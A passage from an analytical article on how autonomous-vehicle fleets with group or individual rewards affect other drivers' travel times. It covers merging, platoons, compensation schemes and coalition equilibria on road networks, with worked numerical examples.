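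| Own time and delay to everyone | 57.7–59.2 | 51.1–51.7 |

In the fastest cases, the AVs were close to the best solution after about 100 simulated days. Random variation in traffic made little difference. The human drivers gained more than the AVs, even when the reward left them out, because an AV that gives up the priority route stops delaying everyone on the other route. Members and outsiders had the same interests in this experiment, so it can't show what a members-only reward does when their interests conflict.

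Psarou and colleagues also argue that their reward leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Their proof assumes that when an AV lengthens its own trip by switching routes, it also lengthens the others' trips in total. That is true at this crossing but false on the river network, where a driver who leaves route A at the user equilibrium loses a little time and saves the others far more. Even a small weight on everyone's delay would therefore change which routes the AVs choose there. The researchers acknowledge that they deliberately chose a rare case, in which the user equilibrium is also the system optimum.

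Their second test used the road network of Saint-Arnoult, where the two differ. Ten of 111 travellers became AVs. Each chose among three routes and trained for 300 days, with β set to 0.3. The AVs learned with the Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) algorithm, which favours routes that have done well or have seldom been tried. The figures in brackets show how much the totals varied.

| What each AV's reward includes | Ten AVs' total (seconds) | All travellers' total (seconds) |
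|---|---|---|
| Own time only | 1,855.1 (2.6) | 27,493.9 (15.6) |
| Own time and delay to other AVs | 1,851.3 (1.6) | 27,494.8 (3.0) |
| Own time and delay to everyone | 1,847.9 (3.4) | 27,488.8 (0.7) |

These effects are tiny. Counting everyone in the reward saved the ten AVs a total of about 7 seconds, or 0.4%, and nearly all of that came from the one AV with the longest trip. Six of the ten got faster, one of them by only 0.03 seconds. All 111 travellers together saved 5 seconds, much less than the variation among the runs with individual rewards.

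When the reward counted only the other AVs, four AVs travelled faster, but total travel time for all travellers rose by about a second. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2026) report in the short version of their paper, published at the AAMAS conference, that adding marginal cost reduced travel times for the AVs and for the system. However, total travel time fell only when the reward counted everyone. The Saint-Arnoult results therefore provide little evidence that the method helps where individual and group interests conflict.

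Reruns also require a lot of computation. Each training day needs one extra simulation per AV, so training 100 AVs for 300 days takes 30,000 extra simulations. Psarou names this as a key limitation and suggests calculating marginal costs only for the AVs that are likely to affect many others.

### Larger tests on real road networks

*URB* provides a broader test. The benchmark includes 29 real road networks, and the preprint by Akman and colleagues reports experiments on three of them. They turned 40% of the drivers into AVs and trained them for 6,000 simulated days, or more than 16 years of daily trips. QMIX and Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization (MAPPO) learned from a group reward, while IQL and Independent Proximal Policy Optimization (IPPO) trained each AV on its own travel time. MAPPO uses shared information to train the cars, but each car then chooses separately.

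QMIX was the only algorithm to beat the human baseline, and only in two of three runs in Saint-Arnoult. Akman and colleagues conclude in the published version that the algorithms "rarely outperformed humans" despite long and costly training.

QMIX's success is some evidence for group rewards, but MAPPO also had a group reward and never beat the baseline. The algorithms with individual rewards also learn differently from these two, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm. A cleaner test would train the same algorithm on both kinds of reward, as Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues did with marginal cost, but would use a large fleet and a true group sum.

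How well AVs appear to do also depends on whom they are compared with. In a *RouteRL* simulation of Manhattan, Akman and colleagues found that AVs arrived earlier than the human drivers around them under every reward tested, although the advantage shrank when the AVs' share of traffic rose from 12.5% to 20%. An AV can be faster than the humans on the same roads but slower than a human driver would have been before the AVs arrived.

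## Merging and lane changes under a group objective

A driver chooses a route once per trip but negotiates for road space every few seconds. A car that lets another merge loses a little time and may save the other car much more. Whether it makes room depends on whose time its objective includes.

### Three cars at a ramp

Suppose car 1 is on a ramp, about to join a motorway lane where car 3 is following car 2. All three drive at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and cars in the same lane must keep their front bumpers at least 30 metres apart. Car 1 is 15 metres ahead of car 2, car 3 is 30 metres behind car 2, and the road ahead is clear. At this speed, a car loses one second for every 25 metres it falls back.

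If car 1 merges ahead of car 2, cars 2 and 3 each have to fall back 15 metres. If neither makes room, car 1 has to fall back 75 metres to merge behind them both.

| Where car 1 merges | Car 1 loses (seconds) | Car 2 loses | Car 3 loses | All three | Cars 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of car 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Between cars 2 and 3 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Behind car 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

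With an individual objective, car 2 keeps its speed, because slowing down would delay it by 0.6 seconds without benefiting it. Car 3 wouldn't benefit from opening a gap either, so car 1 is delayed by 3 seconds. If all three cars minimise their summed delay, car 2 slows down and the total falls to 1.2 seconds.

The outcome depends on which cars form the coalition. If only cars 2 and 3 do, their total delay is lowest when they don't let car 1 merge. If only cars 1 and 2 do, car 2 makes room and their total delay is 0.6 seconds, but car 3 also loses 0.6 seconds, which the coalition's total leaves out.

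Real merges involve costs other than delay. Hard braking is unpleasant, small gaps are dangerous, and a car that runs out of ramp may have to stop. A designer who wants one cost per car has to put all of these on a common scale.

### Adding up safety, comfort and speed

*Cooperative Decision Making of Connected Automated Vehicles at Multi-lane Merging Zone* (Hang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) simulates a merge in which every car is connected and automated. V1 is on the ramp, V2 is in the lane V1 wants to join, and V3 is one lane further over. They start almost level, at 18, 19 and 20 metres per second. V2 can make room by slowing down or by moving into V3's lane, so V3's choices also affect the merge.

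Each car's cost is a weighted sum of three terms:

- The safety term rises when the car gets too close to the vehicle ahead or to a neighbour in the lane it is entering, or closes in on either too fast. It also penalises drifting from the centre of the lane.
- The comfort term rises with the square of the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes.
- The efficiency term is the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed it could be doing, given the speed limit and the vehicle ahead.

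The weights represent driving styles. A moderate car puts 0.5 on safety, 0.3 on comfort and 0.2 on efficiency. An aggressive car puts 0.8 on efficiency and 0.1 each on safety and comfort, while a conservative car puts 0.7 on safety. At every step, a coalition predicts its members' movements over the next five steps and picks the accelerations, steering and lane changes that minimise their combined cost.

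Hang and colleagues define four kinds of coalition. Each car can act alone, two can cooperate while the third acts alone, or all three can form a "grand coalition". The fourth kind is a grand coalition that also includes a car behind V1, which copies V1's decisions after a short delay. Their first test compares the cars acting alone with the grand coalition. In scenario A all three cars are moderate, and in scenario B V1 is aggressive.

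| Cost | A: singly | A: together | Change | B: singly | B: together | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 62,598 | 62,196 | −0.6% | 71,527 | 72,903 | +1.9% |
| V2 | 55,560 | 55,086 | −0.9% | 68,933 | 67,071 | −2.7% |
| V3 | 48,521 | 47,983 | −1.1% | 65,914 | 64,297 | −2.5% |
| Sum | 166,679 | 165,265 | −0.8% | 206,374 | 204,271 | −1.0% |

Cooperation lowers the summed cost by about 1% in both scenarios. In scenario A, every car gains. In scenario B, V1's cost rises by 1,376 in the grand coalition because it drives more slowly there, and an aggressive car's cost function gives lost speed four times as much weight as a moderate car's does. V2 and V3 save 3,479 between them, so the total still falls.

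V1's driving style affected its neighbours' costs much more than cooperation did. V2 and V3 had the same settings in both scenarios, but when all three cars acted individually, replacing a moderate V1 with an aggressive one raised V2's cost by 24% and V3's by 36%. The grand coalition offset only a small part of these increases.

Under the study's rules, a car stays in a coalition only if its share of the cost is no higher than its cost alone, so Hang and colleagues conclude that V1 would refuse to join in scenario B. In a second test, five moderate cars form one coalition, and V2 slows down and then changes lane to make room for two merging cars. When the two cars in the far lane are aggressive instead, they leave the coalition and won't let V2 in, so V2 can only slow down and the merging cars have to speed up. A conservative V2 stays out of any coalition but slows down early to help the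 others merge.

These are early results from a few simulated merges. The costs have no natural unit, so a 1% saving can't be converted into seconds or accidents avoided. Each comparison uses one set of starting positions, and a difference this small might disappear with a different set. The summed cost also leaves out the vehicles behind the coalition, which have to brake if it slows down.

Hang and colleagues left human drivers to future work, and Peng Hang later co-authored a study that includes them. In *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that cooperative methods often overlook individual participants' needs and therefore transfer poorly to roads shared with human drivers. Their method treats the merge as a potential game, in which a single function improves whenever any one vehicle improves its own result by changing its action. The method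 estimates each human driver's preferences and continually updates a measure of how much each vehicle contributes to the result. Both steps significantly raised the rate of successful cooperation, and the researchers also ran a field test.

*Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025) extends cooperation to crossings as well as merges, in traffic with a large share of human drivers. When two or more cooperative vehicles approach from different lanes, they can temporarily depart from the usual right of way or the traffic-light phases, so a car with priority can wait if that resolves the conflict better. *HCOMC* (2025) addresses merging on two-lane highways with both automated and human-driven vehicles. Its main reported gains in safety, traffic efficiency and fuel use are for the vehicles as a group, so they don't show how the human drivers fared.

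### When the driver on the ramp is human

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, tested how AVs treat a driver who isn't one of them. They simulated a motorway with 4 AVs and 20 human-driven vehicles, using standard models of how people follow other cars and change lanes. The car on the ramp was automated in some runs and human-driven in others. The AVs learned under three kinds of reward:

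- An egoistic AV counts only its own driving performance.
- A cooperative AV also counts the other AVs' results.
- A "sympathetic cooperative" AV counts human drivers' results as well, with the same weight as the AVs'.

These are individual rewards with group terms rather than a true group sum. They add up other vehicles' results, whereas the Csömör rewards averaged them. The terms for other vehicles also include a bonus for a successful merge, which has about ten times as much influence as anything else in the reward.

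The researchers trained the AVs for 15,000 episodes, then tested them on 2,000 new ones. When a human was merging, the merge failed in most episodes if the AVs were egoistic or considered only other AVs, and in 12.2% if they also considered humans. When an automated car was merging and the other AVs were egoistic, the merge failed in more than a third of episodes.

A companion paper, *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), shows the contrast between members and outsiders most clearly. It found that AVs that gave weight only to one another let an automated car merge almost every time, while human drivers mostly failed to merge. The merge bonus helps explain this, because an AV that gives human drivers no weight earns no bonus for letting one in.

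The result shows that AVs with a members-only reward don't learn to help outsiders. Humans also mostly failed to merge when the AVs were egoistic, so the result doesn't show that cooperation among AVs made things worse for them.

With a single sympathetic AV in the traffic, 74.4% of human merges failed, and vehicles travelled an average of 268.5 metres per episode, compared with 334.4 metres when all four AVs were sympathetic. In one successful merge, an AV slowed down and moved left to open a space, while the other AVs sped up to clear the road ahead. Toghi and colleagues designed the scenario to require this kind of teamwork and removed episodes in which merging was easy. A car that failed to merge couldn't stop, so it hit the barrier at the end of the ramp. Failure rates on real ramps would therefore be much lower.

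The AV that slows down also delays everyone behind it, including human drivers. Toghi and colleagues measured the distance travelled by AVs and human drivers separately and found that both groups went further than they did with egoistic AVs. Some of that gain must come from avoiding crashes, and the few drivers directly behind the AV can be worse off even if the average distance increases.

How long the AV blocks the lane depends on how much weight its reward gives to human drivers. In the companion paper, strongly sympathetic AVs held traffic back until the human had merged. Weakly sympathetic ones braked briefly, then accelerated past the merging car, which still got in. Performance was best at an intermediate level of altruism.

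### Platoons with closed gaps

The coalition of cars 2 and 3 had a reason to keep its gap closed, and a longer line would delay the merging car more. Waiting for twenty cars to pass at the same 30-metre spacing would delay car 1 by 24.6 seconds, while letting it in at the front would delay the twenty cars by 12 seconds in total. A planner who counts everyone's delay would open the gap, but the coalition would keep it closed because it counts only its members' delay.

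Something similar can happen with platoons, which are lines of vehicles that drive close together under automated control. The short gaps save fuel and road space, but they leave no room for another driver to merge.

Aramrattana, Larsson and colleagues (2020) measured this effect with human drivers in *A Simulation Study on Effects of Platooning Gaps on Drivers*. They asked 37 people in a driving simulator to merge into a platoon of five cars. With 15 metres between the cars, most participants didn't cut in, and those who did sometimes made dangerous manoeuvres or crashed. Gaps of at least 30 metres led to smoother merges and fewer collisions, and participants rated them favourably.

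Wang, van Maarseveen and colleagues (2019), in *Benefits and Risks of Truck Platooning on Freeway Operations Near Entrance Ramp*, studied the effect on traffic as a whole by simulating the A67 motorway in the Netherlands. Their platoons had up to three trucks and following times of 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, or gaps of roughly 10 to 20 metres at 85 km/h. When many trucks were in platoons, congestion eased and more vehicles got through, but more merges failed. In free-flowing traffic with few platoons, the effect was insignificant.

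The road carried more traffic, but this left some of the drivers trying to join it worse off. Wang and colleagues tested three remedies, and the most effective was for trucks to yield when someone needed to merge. Keeping a larger gap at all times gave up some of the gains in traffic flow. Having trucks change lanes wasn't always possible, because traffic in the next lane was moving much faster.

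Very long platoons can slow everyone down. *RLPG* (Yadavalli, Das and Won, 2022) simulated a three-lane highway with a ramp. Small platoons had little effect, but platoons of 20 cut the average speed of all vehicles by up to 47%, and platoons of 30 cut it by up to 56%. Making the merging drivers more assertive hardly helped, because the gaps in the platoons were too small for them to try to merge.

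Yadavalli and colleagues then trained a controller to adjust each gap between 2 and 30 metres. Its reward was +1 when average delay on the highway stayed below a threshold and −1 otherwise, so it counted outsiders' delays as well as the platoon's. Average speed was 31.8% higher with platoons of 20 and 66.3% higher with platoons of 30 than with platoons that never adjusted their gaps. The simulated main road received 3,600 vehicles per hour per lane, well above what a motorway lane normally carries, so less crowded roads would probably benefit less.

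These experiments, all run in simulators, are good evidence that closed gaps obstruct merging drivers. They don't test whether a group reward would cause the obstruction. In the driving-simulator and truck studies, the researchers chose the platoon's gaps. The idea that AVs would learn to shut people out to save their own group time is still inferred from the arithmetic of the reward.

### Compensation for giving way

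In the three-car example, car 2 loses 0.6 seconds by giving way, and car 1 saves 3 seconds. A car that takes both roles loses no time overall as long as another car lets it in at least once for every five times it gives way. Most commuters join a motorway on every trip, so other cars would often let them in, and paying them for each fraction of a second they lose would be more trouble than it is worth.

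A lorry that passes fifty ramps a day and joins the motorway only twice gets a worse deal. By the same arithmetic, it would lose 30 seconds making room at every ramp and save 6 seconds by being let in twice. The time is still trivial, but slowing down and speeding up fifty times also burns fuel. If the lorry and the merging cars belong to different owners, the lorry's owner has a reasonable claim to compensation.

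The Shapley value is one way to set the amount. It assigns each member the average cost that the member adds, taken over every order in which the coalition could assemble. For cars 1 and 2, the cost is 3 seconds for car 1 alone, zero for car 2 alone, and 0.6 seconds if they cooperate. Car 1 therefore adds 3 seconds if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, an average of 1.8. Car 2 adds zero if it joins first and −2.4 if it joins second, an average of −1.2. To reach these shares, car 1 would pay car 2 the equivalent of 1.8 seconds, and each would end up 1.2 seconds better off than without the deal. Car 3, stuck behind them and outside the coalition, would not be compensated for its 0.6-second delay.

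Payments from V2 and V3 could also have kept V1 in the grand coalition. Hang and colleagues define a member's share of the cost by the Shapley value, but when they explain why V1 would leave, they compare only the costs of its own driving. V1 would need more than 1,376 units to gain from joining, and V2 and V3 could together pay up to 3,479 without losing out, so a deal is possible if the cars can agree on what a unit is worth.

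That agreement may be hard to reach, because V1's loss depends on the weight it puts on speed, and its owner has reason to exaggerate that weight. A flat fee for each recorded manoeuvre would be harder to exploit, though it would pay a parcel van as much as an ambulance.

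## Fleets among drivers who re-route freely

A driver on a ramp has no alternative when a platoon closes its gaps, but a commuter who finds one route slower can take another the next day. The fleet of 100 on the river network saved 52 minutes a morning by moving 34 cars to route B, but only because the 900 human drivers kept to their routes. Suppose instead that every human driver always finds the fastest route.

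### An equilibrium for fleets and individuals

In 1988 P. T. Harker's note *Multiple Equilibrium Behaviors on Networks* presented a traffic model in which travellers between some places cooperate while travellers between others don't. Wan builds on it to define a composite equilibrium, which is a split of traffic over the routes that meets two conditions:

- No outsider can find a faster route.
- No fleet can lower its own total travel time by re-routing its cars while everybody else stays put.

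Wan shows that a network of parallel routes always has exactly one such equilibrium. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky found that coalitions typically rule out a settled equilibrium, but in their games each player must pick a single action, whereas Wan treats traffic as a fluid that an operator can divide in any proportion. On the river network, rounding the flows to whole cars changes a trip's duration by about a second at most.

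### Fleets of up to 338 cars

Traffic starts at the user equilibrium, with all 100 fleet cars on route A. One morning the operator moves 34 of them to route B, and trips then take 15.4 minutes on A and 16.8 on B. Human drivers on B can now save more than a minute by switching to A. They keep switching until the two times are equal, which happens only with 755 vehicles on A and 245 on B. So 34 humans replace the 34 fleet cars that left A, and every trip takes 16.4 minutes again.

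The operator still has 66 cars on A and 34 on B. One more fleet car would add 18.4 minutes to the fleet's total on A but only 16.8 on B, so the operator moves more cars to B. More human drivers then take the space on A, and this continues until the fleet has about 28 cars on A and 72 on B. At that point, another fleet car would add about 17.2 minutes on either route.

The fleet now uses route B twice as much as it did when the humans did not switch routes, and it has lost the entire 52-minute saving. No other split would have helped, because as long as some human drivers remain on B, their switching keeps both routes at 16.4 minutes.

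As the fleet grows, it pushes humans off B until none are left there. Suppose the fleet fills all 245 places on B and has its remaining cars on A. If it moves one more car to B, the fleet cars already there lose a total of 245 × 0.0115 = 2.8 minutes, while each fleet car still on A saves 0.0302 minutes. The savings match the loss when 93 fleet cars are on A (93 × 0.0302 = 2.8). The threshold is therefore 245 + 93 = 338 cars, below which the fleet has too few cars on A to make the move worthwhile.

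Wan gives a general formula for the threshold. If every route carries some traffic at the user equilibrium, it is

(smallest value of q t′ on any route) × (sum of 1/t′ over all routes)

On the river network, this is 2.81 × (33.1 + 87.1), or again 338. The threshold varies a lot between networks. It is about a third of the traffic here, but a tenth in Wan's example, which has two roads whose travel times rise linearly.

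Below the threshold, a group reward and an individual objective lead to the same travel times, although they put different cars on each route. A company with 5% of the cars on the river network would neither help nor harm anyone by minimising its fleet's total travel time. This result depends on human drivers switching routes over differences of a few seconds, which drivers who adapt slowly or imperfectly would not do.

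### A fleet of 500

With 500 fleet cars, which is above the threshold, all 500 outsiders take route A. Let f be the number of fleet cars that join them, so route A carries 500 + f vehicles and route B carries 500 − f, all from the fleet. Setting t + f t′, the time that one more fleet car adds to the fleet's total, equal on the two routes gives

5 + (500 + f)²/50,000 + f (500 + f)/25,000 = 15 + 45 (500 − f)²/640,000

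The solution is f ≈ 209, where both sides are about 21.0 minutes. Route A carries 709 vehicles and takes 15.05 minutes. Route B carries 291 and takes 16.98, so no outsider wants to switch to it. The fleet's average trip is

(209 × 15.054 + 291 × 16.985)/500 = 16.18 minutes

Both groups take less time than the 16.40 minutes of the user equilibrium, but each outsider saves 81 seconds while the average fleet car saves about 14. Outsiders get 86% of the roughly 790 minutes saved in total.

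The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Fleet size | Fleet cars on A / B | Outsiders on A / B | Outsiders' average trip (minutes) | Fleet's average trip | Everyone's average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 / 72 | 727 / 173 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 338 | 93 / 245 | 662 / 0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 500 | 209 / 291 | 500 / 0 | 15.1 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| 700 | 359 / 341 | 300 / 0 | 13.7 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
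| 900 | 517 / 383 | 100 / 0 | 12.6 | 15.1 | 14.8 |

A fleet of 900 brings the average trip to within two seconds of the system optimum, even though its operator gives no weight to the other 100 drivers.

### Results for any set of parallel routes

The river network is not a lucky case. Wan proves that the same pattern holds on a whole class of networks, under these assumptions:

- Everybody travels from the same origin to the same destination, over any number of parallel routes.
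- The time on a route depends only on the traffic on that route. It rises smoothly with traffic, and each extra vehicle adds at least as much delay as the one before.
- Each outsider is too small to affect traffic alone and always takes a fastest route.

Under these assumptions, if the coalitions change the amount of traffic on any route, every outsider and the average member of every coalition travel faster than at the user equilibrium. This is true for any number of coalitions. Outsiders do at least as well as the average member of any coalition, and small coalitions do at least as well as large ones.

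Outsiders do better because they are on the fastest routes. A fleet with no cars on one of those routes would benefit from sending one there, because the trip is quick and the car would delay no other fleet cars. So every fleet uses all the outsiders' routes, and it may also use slower ones. Its average travel time therefore can't be below the outsiders' time.

The fleet still gains because it could always restore the old travel times. With 500 outsiders on route A, the operator could put 255 cars on A and 245 on B, and every trip would take 16.4 minutes. It chooses 209 and 291 because that lowers the fleet's total travel time. But members gain only on average. The 291 on route B take 17.0 minutes, about 35 seconds longer than if the fleet didn't exist, so they depend on taking turns with the members on route A to share in the gain.

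When there is only one coalition, Wan also proves that each increase in its size above the threshold lowers the outsiders' travel time, the members' average and the average for all traffic. With several coalitions, only part of this result holds. If members leave one of them to drive independently, the travel times of those who were already outsiders never fall.

### Why members would leave

A member who leaves the 500-car fleet becomes an outsider and takes route A every day, which cuts the trip from an average of 16.18 minutes to 15.05. The remaining 499 cars shift slightly back towards A, but this adds only about half a second to the time on that route. Each day, the leaver saves 1.1 minutes and adds a total of about 4.9 minutes to everyone else's trips.

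Every member has the same incentive to leave, and it grows with the size of the fleet. In a fleet of 900, leaving would save a member about 2.5 minutes a day. But if enough members leave, the fleet falls below 338 cars and everybody is back at 16.4 minutes, including those who left first. Members of a fleet of 500 are better off than with no fleet, but each would do better still by leaving while the other 499 stayed.

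Wan describes this as a two-stage game in which people first decide whether to join a coalition, and then traffic settles into the composite equilibrium. Wan concludes that the only outcome from which nobody would deviate is for everyone to stay out. That is slightly too strong, because on the river network nobody in a fleet of 200 has a reason to leave either, since members and outsiders all take 16.4 minutes. But a fleet that small doesn't reduce congestion, so the practical conclusion is still that free choice doesn't sustain a fleet that does.

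An operator that owns its cars doesn't risk a car leaving, but it may lose passengers, who could arrive a minute earlier by driving themselves. To keep them, it would have to offer something else, such as a lower price or the chance to read on the way.

### When a rival fleet shares the road

The operator might also do better by following a different rule. In an earlier example, from a 2015 paper by Wan, a company lowered its costs by splitting its traffic between two managers who ignored each other. Wan also works out when such a split lowers costs on two parallel routes.

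A single fleet among independent drivers never gains by splitting. A split makes no difference below the threshold, and above it the fleet's total rises because the parts take too little account of the delay they cause one another. Wan also proves that the option to split benefits a fleet exactly as much as the option to move first, by committing to its routes before anyone else chooses. So on the river network, an operator that could predict every driver's reaction would still do no better than by minimising its own fleet's total.

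Splitting a fleet can lower its average cost when there is a rival fleet, because the rival responds by sending more traffic over the higher-cost road. In the earlier example, each of the two equal-sized companies has an average cost of 8.45 per unit when both coordinate all their vehicles. If one of them coordinates only 55% of its vehicles and lets the rest choose for themselves, its average falls to 8.25. Its two-manager split gave the same average, and no other split can do better.

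A company can benefit if it is neither too small nor too large relative to its rivals. A small company already uses only the cheap road, so it has nothing to gain, and a company much larger than its rivals can't shift much of the burden onto them.

Growth also no longer always helps a coalition's members when the coalition has a rival. If a rival fleet controls half of all traffic, a company's average cost rises from 8.27 to 8.47 when it grows from 20% to 40% of all traffic by absorbing independent drivers. Those drivers had used only the lower-cost road, but the company now sends some of its traffic over the higher-cost one.

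On two parallel routes, when a company splits, its rivals and the independent drivers never gain, and total cost never falls. The theorem also implies that when fleets merge into one, nobody outside the merger loses and total cost doesn't rise, though the merging companies may lose.

### The price of collusion

Real road networks are rarely two parallel routes between one origin and one destination. To compare outcomes on other networks, researchers use the price of collusion, the total cost of the worst equilibrium with coalitions divided by that of the worst equilibrium without them. The measure uses the worst equilibrium because some networks have several. *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* (Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, 2010) credits it to Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler, who modelled coalitions whose members care only about their collective welfare. A ratio above 1 means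 coalitions have made traffic worse overall. For the fleet of 500 on the river network, the ratio is 15.6/16.4, or 0.95.

This can happen when travellers have different origins or destinations. Suppose ten company cars can reach a town by a lane or by the main road. The lane takes 1 minute for each car on it. The main road takes 7 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for each vehicle on it. Another 30 vehicles, driven by outsiders coming from a different direction, can only use the main road.

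| | Company cars choose individually | Company cars minimise their total |
|---|---|---|
| Company cars on the lane / main road | 10 / 0 | 7 / 3 |
| Minutes on the lane / main road | 10 / 13 | 7 / 13.6 |
| Company's total (minutes) | 100 | 89.8 |
| Outsiders' total | 390 | 408 |
| Everyone's total | 490 | 497.8 |

With individual objectives, all ten company cars take the lane, because a car that switched to the main road would need 13.2 minutes. An operator moves three of them to the main road. Those three lose 3.6 minutes each, but the seven still on the lane save 3 minutes each, so the company saves 10.2 minutes in total. The 30 outsiders lose 18 minutes in total. The price of collusion is about 1.02.

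These outsiders still take their fastest route, but it is their only one, so they can't leave the road when the fleet moves onto it. On the river network, outsiders are free to leave any route to which a fleet can add traffic. Wan's other assumptions still hold, so the harm comes entirely from dropping the common origin and destination.

Forming a coalition can also raise its members' own costs. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (2009), give an example with two groups that travel between different places. As Wan reports, when one group forms a coalition, both the total cost and the coalition's own average cost rise. A coalition that minimises its own total cost can lose in this way only because outsiders re-route in response.

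In *Traffic Equilibrium Paradoxes* (1991), Catoni and Pallottino had already given numerical examples in which total cost doesn't fall when fewer players act independently. They raised the issue because route guidance systems were supposed to reduce congestion by coordinating drivers. This is still the most important exception for real fleets, since drivers on any city street are going to many different places.

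### How far the guarantee extends

If everybody shares an origin and a destination, the total is safe on many networks besides parallel routes. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that the price of collusion never exceeds 1 on series-parallel networks, which are built by repeatedly joining smaller pieces end to end or side by side. A motorway that divides into two branches, rejoins and then divides into three is one example. The proof assumes that more traffic never shortens a trip and that each extra vehicle adds at least as much delay as the last.

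The proof begins with fleets of equal size, which Cominetti and colleagues had shown never produce a higher total than independent drivers do. Bhaskar and colleagues then gradually move traffic from smaller fleets to larger ones until each fleet reaches its intended size. When travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, the total never increases during these transfers. They then show that curved travel times can't produce a worse ratio.

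This guarantee is weaker than Wan's because it covers only total travel time, and individual groups may not gain. But it means that any limit on how far independent drivers' total travel time can exceed the system optimum also applies to fleets on these networks. With quadratic travel times, the total stays within about 1.63 times the optimum, however the traffic divides into fleets.

### A merger that makes everybody slower

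Bhaskar and colleagues compare fleets with independent drivers. Huang, in *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* (2013), studies mergers between fleets and shows that a merger can raise total travel time even if everyone has the same origin and destination.

One of Huang's examples uses the Braess network, the smallest network that isn't series-parallel. It has a northern route and a southern route, each with two sections. A link leads from the middle of the northern route to the middle of the southern one, so a vehicle can start in the north, cross the link and finish in the south. One company has 2.4 units of traffic, and six small companies have 0.1 units each. The small companies then merge into two companies with 0.3 units each.

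| Section | Travel time with x units of traffic | Traffic before the merger | Traffic after |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, first half | 7x | 1.103 | 1.107 |
| North, second half | 1.8x + 18 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| Link | x + 2 | 0.101 | 0.106 |
| South, first half | 2x + 6 | 1.897 | 1.893 |
| South, second half | 7x | 1.997 | 1.999 |
| Total travel time | | 75.092 | 75.118 |

All the small companies' traffic finishes on the second half of the southern route, so the companies choose only how to get there. Most of their traffic takes the first half of the southern route, and the rest takes the first half of the northern route and then the link. When three of the companies merge, the new company counts the delays that the three used to cause one another. These delays are slightly larger on the first half of the southern route, so the new company sends more vehicles over the link.

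That helps the merged company if nobody else reacts, but vehicles that use the link travel on both 7x sections, where congestion builds up fastest. The large company responds by moving a little traffic from the north to the south. According to a recalculation from Huang's figures, the merged companies and the large company all have about 0.035% more travel time than before.

An increase that small would be too small to notice on a real road. The example disproves a general rule, but it gives no reason to expect serious harm from mergers. If all three units of traffic in this network were independent drivers, total travel time would be 79.6, well above the total with fleets, before or after the merger. Huang left open whether coalitions can ever do worse than independent drivers when everyone shares an origin and a destination.

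Huang also proves that mergers can't raise the total if travel times rise linearly with traffic and the network is "well-designed", meaning that the system optimum never puts less traffic on any road as total traffic grows. Every series-parallel network with convex travel times is well-designed. The Braess example is not, because the optimal traffic on the link falls over part of the range as total traffic grows.

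Huang's other example still has parallel routes, but the travel time on one of its three roads rises with the eleventh power of traffic instead of linearly. When two of the three companies merge, the total rises by 0.0004%. The river network's travel times are also nonlinear, so Huang's guarantee doesn't cover it. But it has only two routes, and Wan's theorem on splitting, applied in reverse, rules out any such increase.

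## Fleets among drivers who adapt slowly or imperfectly

A small fleet on the river network can't change anybody's travel time if every human driver switches routes to save a few seconds, but few drivers do. Some keep to a route because they know it or like it, and others never learn that the alternative has become faster. A fleet that minimises its own total travel time can then gain at these drivers' expense.

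### A hundred fleet cars on the short route

Suppose habit and taste keep 650 of the 1,000 drivers on route A and 350 on route B, even though the drivers on B could save more than four minutes by switching. A fleet then replaces 100 drivers, 65 from A and 35 from B, and its operator sends all 100 cars over A.

| | Before the fleet | With the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on A / B | 650 / 350 | 685 / 315 |
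| Minutes on A / B | 13.5 / 17.9 | 14.4 / 17.3 |
| Fleet cars' average trip (minutes) | none | 14.4 |
| Human drivers' average trip | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Everyone's average trip | 15.0 | 15.3 |

Compared with the drivers they replaced, the fleet cars save 61 minutes in total. The 900 remaining drivers lose 375. Those on B gain about half a minute each because the road is emptier, but nearly twice as many are on A, where trips take almost a minute longer. (The figures for the river network in this section come from the published travel-time formulas, unless the text attributes them to a simulation.)

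This doesn't contradict Wan's theorems, which compare a fleet's effects with the user equilibrium. Human drivers still average less than the 16.4 minutes of that equilibrium, but they started away from it, within 11 seconds of the lowest possible average, because people who stayed on B out of habit kept route A fairly clear. The fleet cars aren't routed by habit, so they fill the space on A and push traffic back towards the user equilibrium.

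If drivers re-routed freely, they would leave no space for the fleet to fill. *The Penetration Rate Effect of Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2019) assumes that they do. In its model, a central controller minimises the fleet's overall travel time, while every other vehicle takes its own quickest route. Under this assumption, 105 of the 350 drivers on B in the river network would have moved to A before the fleet arrived.

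### Whether the group reward is to blame

A hundred AVs with individual objectives would do the same harm. Each would take A, because A takes 14.4 minutes and B takes 17.3. The operator also chooses A, but by a narrower margin, since moving one car to B would add 17.3 minutes to the fleet's total and remove 17.1.

When the fleet has more than about 104 cars, the operator starts to keep some of them off A, and the group reward harms human drivers less than individual objectives would. If 200 AVs each minimised their own travel time, all of them would take A. They would average 15.4 minutes, longer than the drivers they replaced, and human drivers would average 15.9. An operator who minimises the fleet's total travel time sends only 154 of the 200 over A, and human drivers then average 15.3 minutes.

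The table shows the operator's choice for other fleet sizes, with the remaining human drivers always split 65 to 35 between A and B.

| Fleet size | Fleet cars on A / B | Fleet's average trip (minutes) | Human drivers' average trip | Everyone's average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 / 0 | 14.38 | 15.41 | 15.31 |
| 200 | 154 / 46 | 14.87 | 15.28 | 15.20 |
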